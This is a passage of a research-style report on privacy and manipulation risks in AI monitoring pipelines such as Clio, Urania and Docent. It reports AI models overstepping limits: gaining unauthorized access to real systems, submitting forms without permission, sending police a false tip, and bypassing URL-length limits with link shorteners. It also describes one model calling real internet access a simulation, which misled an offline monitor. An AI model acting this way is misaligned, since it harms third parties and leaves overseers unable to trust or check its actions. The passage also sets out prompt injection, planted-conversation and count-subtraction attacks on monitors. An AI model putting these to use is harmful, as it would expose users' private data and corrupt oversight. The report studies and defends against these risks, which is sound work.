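Clio's labelling model reads paraphrases of conversations, and an experiment with a cruder pipeline indicates how much this matters. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) used 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. Each conversation had a 60% chance of containing a "canary", a unique planted string such as an invented email address. The pipeline grouped the conversations by their characteristic words and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had at least one in their published description.

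The result of 50 out of 52 is close to what one would expect. If canaries appear in 60% of conversations, three quotations chosen at random will include at least one canary about 94% of the time. The test shows that a large cluster does not protect its members if the description repeats what one of them wrote. It does not estimate how often Clio leaks, because it did not use a language model that writes labels in its own words.

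Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and strings that resembled the canaries. No canaries remained in the descriptions, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. He did not test the two defences separately, but his figures suggest that the deletions prevented most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two of the clusters with canaries had not leaked in the first run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of these 32 had leaked before the deletions, and the size threshold could not have fixed those because it did not withhold them.

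The deletions worked so well partly because Mehta knew what his canaries looked like. Pattern matching can find an email address, but it would miss "the only midwife on the island". Clio relies on language models to catch descriptions like this.

### Safety runs and reports on single users

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy auditor, and can link results to individual accounts. These safeguards would otherwise hide some of the abuse that investigators are looking for. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio drew attention to "several accounts" that turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission, which a minimum cluster size could have hidden.

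Anthropic has switched off some safeguards and restricts the results to authorized staff instead. This changes the labelling model's input less than it changes what staff see. The model still reads short summaries without account identifiers, but it now also names small clusters, where all the summaries may come from three or four people.

In another Anthropic system, one model reads a single user's history. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how the company has monitored the feature that lets Claude operate a computer since that feature launched in October 2024. A request to click a button could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern across many requests shows which it is.

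The system first summarizes each interaction separately. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary contains only a few hundred. A second model call then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the user's activity. The report sorts it into types, assesses possible harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer who suspects a violation after reading the report opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

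Three hundred 300-token summaries of one person's conversations would total 90,000 tokens, about nine times the input of a Clio labelling call, and would give a fairly complete picture of how that person uses the service. A Clio labelling call can include text from a hundred people but contains almost nothing about each of them. The number of users in a call is therefore a poor measure of how much the call reveals.

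The two systems also protect privacy differently. Clio tries to make its output safe enough for a wider audience, whereas Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations. Their method doesn't depend on a model removing names successfully, but Anthropic couldn't share the summaries more widely.

Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. The reports on users are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. Anthropic's reviewers found them "highly reliable", but Sumers and colleagues give no figure. As an example of what open-ended reading can find, they report that the system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically cover.

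### A labelling model that reads only keywords

Clio's safeguards depend on how well language models follow instructions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much the results of an analysis can depend on any one record. Let \(M\) be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let \(x\) and \(x'\) be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an additional conversation. \(M\) is \((\varepsilon, \delta)\)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set \(E\) of possible outputs,

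\[
\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.
\]

Suppose \(\varepsilon = 0.1\) and \(\delta\) is negligible. If some output has a 10% chance of appearing without the nurse's conversation, it has at most an 11.1% chance with it, so a reader of the output can learn very little about whether she is in the data. A larger \(\varepsilon\) gives a weaker guarantee.

Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, avoid the difficulty by passing the labelling model only a few keywords. Their system, developed at Google, works as follows:

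1. A language model summarizes each conversation separately, and the software embeds the summaries.
2. A differentially private version of k-means calculates cluster centres with added noise, so that no single conversation can move them much. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and keeps these assignments internal.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the cluster if the result falls below a threshold.
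4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from these keywords.

The noise added to a keyword's count takes the whole-number value \(z\) with a probability proportional to \(e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}|z|/5}\), where \(\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}\) is the part of the privacy budget set aside for keywords. In the strictest setting, \(\varepsilon_{\text{hist}} = 1\), the noise shifts a count by about five on average. That is small compared with the count of a keyword that fits 60 of the sampled conversations, but large enough to hide a keyword that fits only the nurse's. The name of her hospital is very unlikely to be on the keyword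 list, because the researchers also built the list with methods that favour words shared by many conversations.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, emphasize that the model that writes the final summary in step 5 never sees the original conversations. But in step 1, a language model reads every conversation, as Clio's extractor does. Urania therefore removes most of what a model learns in the call that combines many users, but does not reduce access to individual conversations.

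The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so someone who has discussed an illness in 50 conversations gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues call protecting whole users an open problem. The values of \(\varepsilon\) in their experiments are also large. The strictest setting uses 2 for clustering and 1 each for keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list. The total is 5, so one conversation could make an output up to \(e^5 \approx 148\) times more likely. The loosest setting totals 17, which raises the factor to about 24 million. That is almost no guarantee, though these are worst-case bounds and the actual leakage may be far smaller.

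To test for leakage, the researchers measured how well summaries published by Urania and by a simplified copy of Clio revealed whether one sensitive conversation was among 100 synthetic ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty, Urania scored 0.53 and the copy of Clio 0.58. This difference is too small to support Knop and Liu's conclusion that Urania offers "significantly stronger protection", because with 200 runs, half of them including the sensitive conversation, chance alone typically shifts such a score by about 0.04. The attack was simple and did poorly against both systems.

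Stronger privacy settings made Urania find fewer topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. Urania found 91% without any noise, 72% at the loosest private setting and 8% at the strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Most of the loss comes from the clustering step, which places some centres so far from the data that no conversation belongs to them. If noise then pushes an empty cluster over the size threshold, the software gives it random keywords, and the model writes a label for it even though it contains no conversations.

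Language models that compared the two systems' summaries nevertheless preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This preference is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses more readily than models do.

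A developer might accept this loss of detail when publishing statistics on common uses, but could not accept it when investigating misuse, because the noise that hides the nurse's conversation would also hide a handful of accounts that resell access to Claude.

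## Can users manipulate the models that read their conversations?

Users write part of every conversation that a monitoring pipeline reads, and some have reasons to influence the result. They can try prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a user's message to the chatbot could include an order for the worker model to answer the pipeline's question in a certain way. This can work because the pipeline's instructions and the user's words reach the worker model as one sequence of tokens. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

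A user who attacks a monitor can't tell whether her text had any effect, because she sees the chatbot's answers but not the monitor's. She can test her text beforehand, though, if the developer sells access to the model that does the monitoring, as Anthropic did with both of Clio's published models.

An attacker may want to extract another user's data, corrupt the pipeline's statistics, or hide misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial actions could hide harmful behaviour from Clio, and they recommend using other methods alongside it.

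### Injection against judges and classifiers

Most of the evidence on how often injection works comes from models that grade or classify other people's text, which is close to a worker model's job. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites one study in which attacks with computer-optimized text succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts. In another, attacks with text refined by repeated trial and selection succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Google.

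*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same 73.8%. It also reports that attacks transferred from one open model to another in 50.5% to 62.6% of cases, so rehearsing on a different model can still help an attacker. Attacks through the system prompt were considerably more effective than attacks through the content to be judged, but a monitored user can write only the content.

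Models can also be manipulated when they summarize or label text. *LongPIBench* (2026) planted instructions in long inputs. When deepseek-llm-7b-chat, a small open model, summarized emails, simple attacks succeeded between 34% and 79% of the time. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks in industrial paperwork, which succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The rate was 59% when the model assigned customs categories and 64% when it classified hazards.

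None of these experiments attacked a monitoring pipeline, and several used small models weaker than current commercial ones. A pipeline with several steps is also a harder target than a single judge. In Clio, planted text reaches the labelling model only if it survives the extractor's two-sentence paraphrase.

### How planted conversations defeat a size threshold

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get through all of Clio's steps and learn one person's illness. Suppose the nurse has asked the chatbot about an illness, and a former colleague wants to know what it is. In the study's threat model, he knows her age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of diseases she might have. He can open several accounts, query the models that Clio uses, and read the finished cluster descriptions. He cannot see her conversation or anything else inside the pipeline.

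He also knows the minimum cluster size, which the researchers set at 50. The smallest cluster in a published view of Clio's results contained 51 conversations, which suggests that the real minimum was similar at the time.

A minimum cluster size protects people only if the members of a cluster are independent of one another. The colleague plants 49 conversations about a woman of the nurse's age with her symptom. If k-means places her conversation with them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise the 49 fall short and the cluster disappears. The existence of the description therefore suggests that she is in the data, and any illness in it that he did not plant is probably hers. In general, if the minimum is \(m\) and the attacker wrote \(p\) of the conversations, a cluster that only just passes the threshold hides the target among

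\[
m - p
\]

people. With 50 and 49, that leaves only the nurse.

In *Research highlight*, a post on his privacy blog, Damien Desfontaines identifies this as a new version of an old attack on k-anonymity, which requires each person's data to be indistinguishable from that of at least \(k-1\) others. Specialists have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against people who can add records of their own.

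Prompt injection is the new part. A label normally describes what the conversations in a cluster share, so it would omit the nurse's illness, which only one of these 50 mentions. The researchers worded the planted conversations so that their text stayed in the extractor's output and then led the labelling model to include medical history in the description.

Clio also has a minimum number of accounts, so the colleague may have to spread his 49 conversations over many accounts. Annamalai and colleagues consider this realistic because Anthropic has found networks of automated accounts on Claude.

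### What the attack recovered

The researchers rebuilt Clio from its published prompts and tested it on 100 targets. Each run combined 1,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset with a synthetic conversation for one target and the attacker's planted conversations. The targets' details came from a database of artificial patient records covering 47 diseases. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed each target's disease from what the attacker already knew, without seeing Clio's output.

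An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom named the right disease for 39% of targets when Claude models ran the pipeline, compared with 22% by guessing. When the pipeline ran on Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the attacker succeeded for 81%. Knowing five symptoms raised the success rate with Qwen 3 to nearly 100%, but it also raised the rate for guessing to 50%.

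These rates include lucky guesses, because the attacker guesses when no description reveals the disease. The last column, from a later version of the paper, counts only the diseases that the attacker could confidently read from a description.

| Models running the pipeline | Correct, one symptom known | Correct, five symptoms known | Read from a description, five symptoms known |
|---|---|---|---|
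| None (guessing only) | 22% | 50% | – |
| Claude | 39% | 63% | 26% |
| LLaMA 3 | 42% | 60% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 71% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 | 81% | 93% | 77% |

The figures for Claude are consistent. Clio's descriptions revealed 26 of the 100 diseases to the attacker, and correctly guessing half of the other 74 from medical common sense adds 37, for a total of 63.

However, the attacker can tell which answers he read from a description and which he guessed. In the original experiments, every disease he read from a description was correct. He can keep those answers and discard the guesses, so the average understates how serious the leak is for the people it affects.

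The comparison also depends on how good the guesser is. When the researchers gave it an example for each disease, its accuracy from one symptom rose from 22% to 36%. The accuracy of a simpler version of the attack, which searches the descriptions for keywords, rose from 34% to 44% with Claude models, so its advantage over guessing shrank from 12 percentage points to eight.

### Why the auditor passed every leak

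Clio's privacy auditor is meant to remove any description that exposes someone. Annamalai and colleagues gave it the 163 descriptions, across all four model families, from which the attacker had confidently identified a disease. It flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the highest privacy score. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every family made no difference.

The auditor's stated reasons for its high scores were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the age, gender and symptoms were common. This reasoning is mostly correct by the scale in its instructions, since a description of a woman in her thirties with a kidney infection fits many thousands of people. The description reveals the nurse's illness only to someone who knows that she is the one real person in the cluster. The auditor has no information about who wrote the conversations, so a more capable auditor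 with the same input would have the same problem.

The instructions for Clio's extractor list only identifiers such as names, so one could object that Clio never promised to remove diseases. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's designers describe the whole system as privacy-preserving and define private information broadly.

They also ran a version of the attack on details that the instructions more clearly cover. The 100 targets were requests to build an app, each with a company's name and a random 24-character API key (a password for software) that nobody could guess. The attacker knew the type of app and the company, and he recovered the key in 56% of cases. But the target conversations asked the chatbot to reproduce the name and key exactly, which probably made the extractor more likely to copy them.

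Anthropic tells users that extensive testing has confirmed that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information. The tests that Tamkin and colleagues published measured accidental leaks in ordinary conversations, and their list of remaining privacy risks doesn't mention planted conversations. Desfontaines thinks privacy claims should meet the standard of cryptography, where nobody takes a new protocol seriously unless its designers specify which attackers it can withstand.

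### Would it work on Anthropic's own system?

The attack ran on a copy of Clio, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the target conversations and was instructed to include the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history in a single message in each one. Real users often leave some of this out. The copy also used a newer labelling model because the original was no longer available.

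The runs were also small. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the success rate fell from 63% in runs of 1,000 conversations to 54% in runs of 10,000 and 52% in runs of 100,000, the largest size tested. Guessing alone gives 50%. In larger runs, the target's conversation is less likely to land in the planted cluster. At 100,000 conversations, the attacker still read the diseases of two of the 100 targets, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

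Anthropic published its position in August 2026, in a threat model for the usage data that it shares with outside researchers. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible, "but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It gives several reasons:

- The company announces the sampling period only after a study, so the attacker doesn't know when to plant conversations or what question the study will ask.
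- The planted conversations have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic.
- They have to form a cluster that is large enough to pass the minimums.
- The resulting description has to get past automated and human review.

Random sampling is the strongest of these points. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of its traffic a study covers. If the share were 1%, the colleague would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 sampled, and the nurse's conversation would still be included in only one study in 100. Planting more wouldn't improve those odds. If the attack then succeeds in 2% of cases, his chance per study is about one in 5,000, assuming he knows five of her symptoms.

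Keeping the question secret also helps protect against manipulation. The researchers tailored their planted text to Clio's standard question about the user's overall request, and the text might not work if the question were worded differently.

Automated review adds little, given the auditor's record, and human review is harder to assess. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing the data from the 2026 studies, and they might notice one that mentions a single patient's age and illness. Annamalai and colleagues therefore built a less conspicuous version of the attack. With Claude models, only 18% of the resulting descriptions mentioned age or gender, down from all of them, and the success rate barely changed, at 64%. They did not test whether people would notice these descriptions.

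Anthropic's audit indicates that users' wording can reach the cluster descriptions in the real pipeline. The outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description contained phrases from the project's text, which many unrelated users had included in their conversations. This did not reveal anyone's identity. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions so that they repeat less of the distinctive phrasing in conversations, and to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Both changes would also hinder an attacker.

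A higher minimum makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. If the minimum were 500, the attacker would have to plant 499 conversations and perhaps use hundreds of accounts. Filtering out duplicates would also make the attack harder, though he could reword each conversation.

Anthropic's judgement therefore seems reasonable for a particular person in a large public study, but it is less convincing for small or selective runs. Annamalai and colleagues consider runs of 1,000 or 10,000 conversations inherently unsafe, and a study that selected only health questions could include a much larger share of the relevant conversations than a general study would.

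The attacker also needs to see the output. If Clio's results stay inside the company, he needs an employee who reads them and is curious enough to look for the nurse. Soon after the attack appeared, Desfontaines suggested that Clio might not need a mathematical guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic did not share the data publicly. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has released the aggregate data from its three outside studies and hopes to expand the programme.

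### Corrupting the statistics

An attacker who wants to distort a study doesn't need a particular victim, so random sampling is much less of an obstacle. If his conversations make up 1% of the traffic, they will make up about 1% of the sample.

The number of conversations a user must plant to inflate a topic depends on the topic's size. Each of Anthropic's outside studies used about 250,000 conversations. A topic that makes up 1% of that sample has 2,500 conversations, and doubling it would require planting conversations equal to about 1% of all eligible traffic. A topic with only 50 conversations makes up 0.02%, so doubling it takes a fiftieth as many. Planting conversations is therefore a poor way to change a headline figure such as the share of programming, but it could make a rare use look twice as common.

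In its threat model, Anthropic treats skewing the results as a problem of research integrity rather than privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons as the privacy attack.

Networks of automated accounts have already produced large clusters without trying to influence research. Besides the spam network of 2024, Clio found many accounts that used one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Until Anthropic removed them, a study of usage could have counted their conversations as ordinary demand. These cases also show that an attacker risks detection, because Clio's safety runs look for patterns such as large numbers of similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio grouped several attempts whose formats would have evaded simple text matching.

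Prompt injection could distort results with fewer conversations, depending on which call it affects. Planted text in an extractor call can falsify only one summary, but a planted summary that changes the name a labelling call gives a cluster mislabels every conversation in it. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues changed cluster descriptions this way, but the attacker had written nearly everything in those clusters, so it doesn't show that a few planted summaries could rename a cluster of strangers' conversations.

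### Marking text and training models

A simple defence is to mark the untrusted text, for example by placing it between tags and telling the model that everything inside is data. Clio's published labelling prompt puts the summaries between tags, but the attack still worked. Ordinary tags are a weak boundary because a user can type them too. Spotlighting, a stronger version, alters the untrusted text throughout, for instance by inserting a special character between words, so that the model can recognize it at every point.

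Developers can also train a model to resist injection. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) trained a model on varied examples of attacks and taught it to reason about the instructions that a text contains. Training raised the failure rate of one simple attack hidden in outside material from 25.6% to 92.4%, and that of an attack combining several techniques from 10.4% to 98.2%. PromptArmor, a defence that tries to detect injected text, stopped 41.4% of the simple attacks and 80.2% of the combined ones.

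Defence rates measured against a fixed set of attacks overstate the protection, because an attacker who can rehearse will look for a wording that works and then use it in every planted conversation. A 92.4% rate suggests that about one in 13 would get through, but such an attacker might get all 49 through. Annamalai and colleagues note that many published defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Some newer designs, built mainly for agents that use tools, keep instructions and data apart in the software itself, but it is unclear how to apply them to open-ended summaries of millions of conversations.

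### Restricting the output to fixed labels

Fixed labels limit what a successful injection can achieve. If the software rejects every answer that isn't on the list, a manipulated OpenAI classifier cannot write out the nurse's diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues agree that such a system is unlikely to leak free text.

A manipulated model can still choose the wrong label, as the 59% success rate on customs categories shows. So fixed labels protect other users' data much better than they protect the statistics.

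Counts of labels can also reveal something about a person. OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. If a result combines exactly 100, an attacker who controls 99 of them and knows their labels can subtract those from the total to learn the last person's label. Anthropic's threat model gives a similar example without an attacker. If 70 conversations in a cluster of 100 have low frustration and 29 have medium, the remaining one must have high. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person.

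Annamalai and colleagues argue that comparable systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable in principle, because their published privacy analyses don't mention planted conversations or injection. They did not attack these systems. The subtraction attack would also need all 99 of the attacker's accounts to end up in the same sample and group as the target.

### What differential privacy fixed

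Differential privacy addresses the weakness in the size threshold because its guarantee for each conversation holds even if an attacker wrote all the others. Google's Urania, which labels clusters from noisy keyword counts, offers this guarantee.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a simplified version of Urania whose keyword list included every possible disease. The attacker again knew five symptoms. With Clio, every disease he read from a description was correct. With Urania at \(\varepsilon = 25\), between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the models, so he could no longer trust what he read. At \(\varepsilon = 50\), the range was 58% to 100%, and the protection disappeared with Qwen 3.

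The formal guarantee at \(\varepsilon = 25\) is almost meaningless, because it lets one conversation make an output up to \(e^{25}\), or about 72 billion, times more likely. The noise stopped this attack, but a better one could still succeed under that guarantee. But the test was harder on Urania than normal use, because a rare disease would probably not be on its usual keyword list.

The protection makes Urania miss topics and also makes its descriptions less accurate. The noise can add a disease to a description when nobody in the cluster mentioned it, which misleads the attacker but also an analyst who wants to know what people ask about.

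## What changes when a model can search the stored conversations itself?

In a fixed pipeline such as Clio, the developer's software determines what each model call reads. An extractor that finds something odd in the nurse's letter can mention it in the summary, but it can't retrieve her other conversations. An investigator agent can, because the software around it provides tools such as a search function and a command that opens a transcript.

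Let \(h_t\) be everything in the agent's context window at step \(t\), \(a_t\) the action it chooses, and \(D(a_t)\) what the store of conversations returns. Then

\[
a_t \sim f_\theta(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_t,\, D(a_t)).
\]

The agent's context grows with every search, so one user's words can influence whose conversation it opens next. If the context window fills up, the agent can continue from notes on what it has read.

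Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find people who forge nursing licences. The agent searches for "nursing licence", opens a dozen matches and notices that several forgeries mention the same hospital. It then searches for that hospital and finds the nurse's application letter, which mentions it too. The agent reads the whole letter, including her name. The analyst didn't ask for her letter and could not have predicted that the agent would read it.

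### Docent

One publicly available tool for this kind of work is Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to analyze the transcripts of AI agents, which record what an agent wrote and did during a task. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, so few people would read many of them in full.

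A user loads a collection of transcripts and describes a pattern in ordinary language, such as cases where the agent needed the internet but couldn't connect. A language model then searches every transcript for it. A later addition, the Docent Agent, investigates broader questions and returns a report. Transluce's example is asking why an agent fails on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. For questions about quantities, such as each model's average score, the Docent Agent uses a structured query language like those used for ordinary databases.

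Some of Docent's findings led directly to repairs. It showed that agents were trying to use software packages missing from their test environment. *Introducing Docent* reports that adding the packages raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved on InterCode, a coding benchmark, from 68.6% to 78%. Docent also helped explain why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. These are faults in the tests as much as in the models, and an average score would have hidden them.

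Docent can also work much like Clio. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) announced a format for writing an analysis as a series of steps. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common use in which, in one step, a model answers the same question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the answers by cause. The user can inspect each step's inputs, prompts and outputs. With a plan like this, an investigation can change between rounds while the model still reads each transcript separately.

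Docent's published examples concern agents taking tests. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes similar AI tools that search the centre's own test records for cheating. But Docent accepts any transcripts its user supplies, so a company could also use it to search its customers' conversations.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

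In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

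Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, too few for spot checks to find reliably. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

The review was fast partly because Anthropic used what it calls an agentic search, in which a model helps decide where to look. But the search missed a set of transcripts from runs in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. An investigator agent can fail to open a relevant transcript, and its report won't show that the transcript was skipped.

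Anthropic then searched more exhaustively by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The conclusion still depends on the scan's patterns and on Claude's judgement, but no agent had to guess which transcripts were worth checking.

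The scan covered tests, training environments and the logs of agents working for other agents. Anthropic's list ends with "and more", so it doesn't expressly rule out customers' conversations. The evidence that the July review excluded them is clearer, because the tests it covered ran on separate infrastructure without access to customer data.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that they involved less serious behaviour, including exploiting basic software flaws and submitting forms without permission, and that the company said they had "minimal real-world impact". Most of the examples in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* come from tests, but one comes from a company researcher's own use of Claude. Another shows that a record of everything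 an agent did is of little help until a person or a model looks in the right place: on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

### Do agents search consumers' conversations?

Other investigator agents examine a model instead of an archive. The alignment auditing agents that Anthropic introduced in 2025 looked for flaws that researchers had planted in test models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task or its environment, watch how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

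OpenAI uses real conversations in its alignment tests, but the auditors don't search for them. The company removes identifying details from a fixed set of conversations and has different models continue each one from the same point. The models' role is more like that of Clio's extractor than an investigator, because the developer chooses what each model reads.

Anthropic let a copy of Claude Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code to review its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An agent with this access can follow a question from one person's messages to another's, though these messages come from staff, not customers.

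None of these accounts describes an agent that can freely search consumers' conversations. Their silence is only weak evidence about what companies do internally, because a developer has little reason to announce such a tool. The risks below would apply if one existed, and some already apply to agents that search staff messages.

### Putting one person's details together

An agent can gather much more about one person than Clio's labelling call, which reads very little about each of many people. With a context window of one million tokens, the agent could hold up to 1,000 average conversations in full, all chosen because they seemed to concern the nurse.

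Anthropic's fixed pipeline for monitoring computer use also brings one user's activity together in a single model call. But its software determines which summaries are grouped together, whereas an agent can also connect accounts through their content.

Suppose the nurse has a second account, under another email address, where she asks about sleeping pills and mentions night shifts on a particular ward. Neither conversation alone identifies the person taking the pills. But if the hospital employs 600 nurses, 30 of them work on that ward, and one in 30 nurses is applying for jobs, then on average one person fits all three facts, and her application letter gives her name. Other people's conversations can add details, such as a colleague's complaint about someone who falls asleep at work, so an agent could build a profile of a person who has never used the chatbot.

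The profile could also be wrong. If two nurses fit the same description, an agent might mistake them for one person and then treat every later detail as confirmation.

Anthropic's study of its July incidents gives some reason to worry about this. In one incident, Mythos 5 had reached the real internet but kept describing it as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite fair, since the researchers asked the copies directly and the original model had to raise the question itself. The model was also trying to win a hacking exercise, not investigating users. Still, the gap is large, so a practical check would be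 to have separate model calls assess each piece of evidence on its own before anyone acts on an agent's conclusion.

### Subtracting one count from another

A developer could try to avoid these problems by letting the agent count conversations but not open them. Suppose the store answers only with totals and refuses to give any total below 100. An agent, or an employee directing it, asks two questions:

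1. How many users who sought help with nursing applications also asked about depression? The answer is 137.
2. How many did so, leaving out users who mentioned the nurse's hospital? The answer is 136.

Both totals pass the minimum. If the nurse is the only applicant who mentioned that hospital, the difference shows that she asked about depression:

\[
137 - 136 = 1.
\]

If she had not asked about it, the two answers would have been equal. The agent can check whether she is the only applicant the exclusion removes by counting all the applicants with and without it. Totals of 2,410 and 2,409 would confirm that it removes only one.

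Raising the minimum to 1,000 wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could choose larger groups that also differ by one person. Rejecting pairs of similar questions wouldn't solve it either, because the agent could spread the same difference over a longer series of counts, no two of which look suspicious together.

Clio's fixed pipeline is less exposed to this method because an analyst receives groups that the software has formed and can't redraw them around one person. Planted conversations can get around that restriction, as the attack on the copy of Clio showed, but an agent with a query tool doesn't need to plant any. It could also expose someone by accident. If it breaks its results down by occupation, town and employer, it could put two tables into a report that reveal a person when a reader subtracts one from the other.

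Random noise helps if the number of questions is limited. Say the store adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each count. The difference between two counts then has a standard deviation of \(5\sqrt{2}\), or about 7, which easily hides a true difference of 1. But if the agent can repeat the pair \(k\) times and receive fresh noise each time, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to

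\[
\frac{5\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{k}}.
\]

After 1,000 repetitions, the remaining noise is about 0.22, so the difference of 1 stands out clearly. Few employees would send 2,000 nearly identical queries, but an agent could do it quickly. The store could return the same noisy answer whenever a question is repeated, but the agent could then reword the question or ask for an equivalent combination of groups.

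Differential privacy deals with this by setting a total budget. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of \(\varepsilon\) for successive answers add up. If each answer uses 0.1 and the budget is 1, the store can give only ten answers. Everyone who might share results has to draw on the same budget. Otherwise, ten agents could each ask ten questions and combine the answers.

None of this helps if the same agent can also open the transcripts, because it could then read the nurse's question instead of inferring it from two totals.

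### Private data, planted text and a way out

An attacker also has more to gain from prompt injection against an investigator agent than against an extractor. If a user plants an instruction in her own conversation and the agent obeys it, the agent can search everyone else's conversations, whereas an extractor could reveal only what is in hers.

The planted text might tell the agent to look for passwords and then open a web address that contains what it found. Opening the address sends the passwords to the attacker's server. This kind of theft requires an agent that can read private data, reads text from people the developer doesn't trust (which is how the attacker gives it instructions), and can send data outside. Software developers call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

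An agent that searches stored conversations always has access to both private data and untrusted text, so the remaining defence is to close every channel that could carry data out. Taking away the web browser is not enough, because an email tool, a package installer or a shared document could also carry data out. So could a written report, if the program that displays it automatically loads images from addresses the agent has written.

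The October disclosures include a case of models getting around a restriction on such a channel. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, partly to hinder injection attacks. According to Search Engine Journal, several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get past the limit. They were trying to finish their tasks, and nothing in the report indicates that an attacker had told them to do it, but an attacker could benefit from the same behavior.

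Text in a transcript can mislead the model reading it, even if nobody planted the text to do so. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the July incidents. It reports that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation convinced the monitor.

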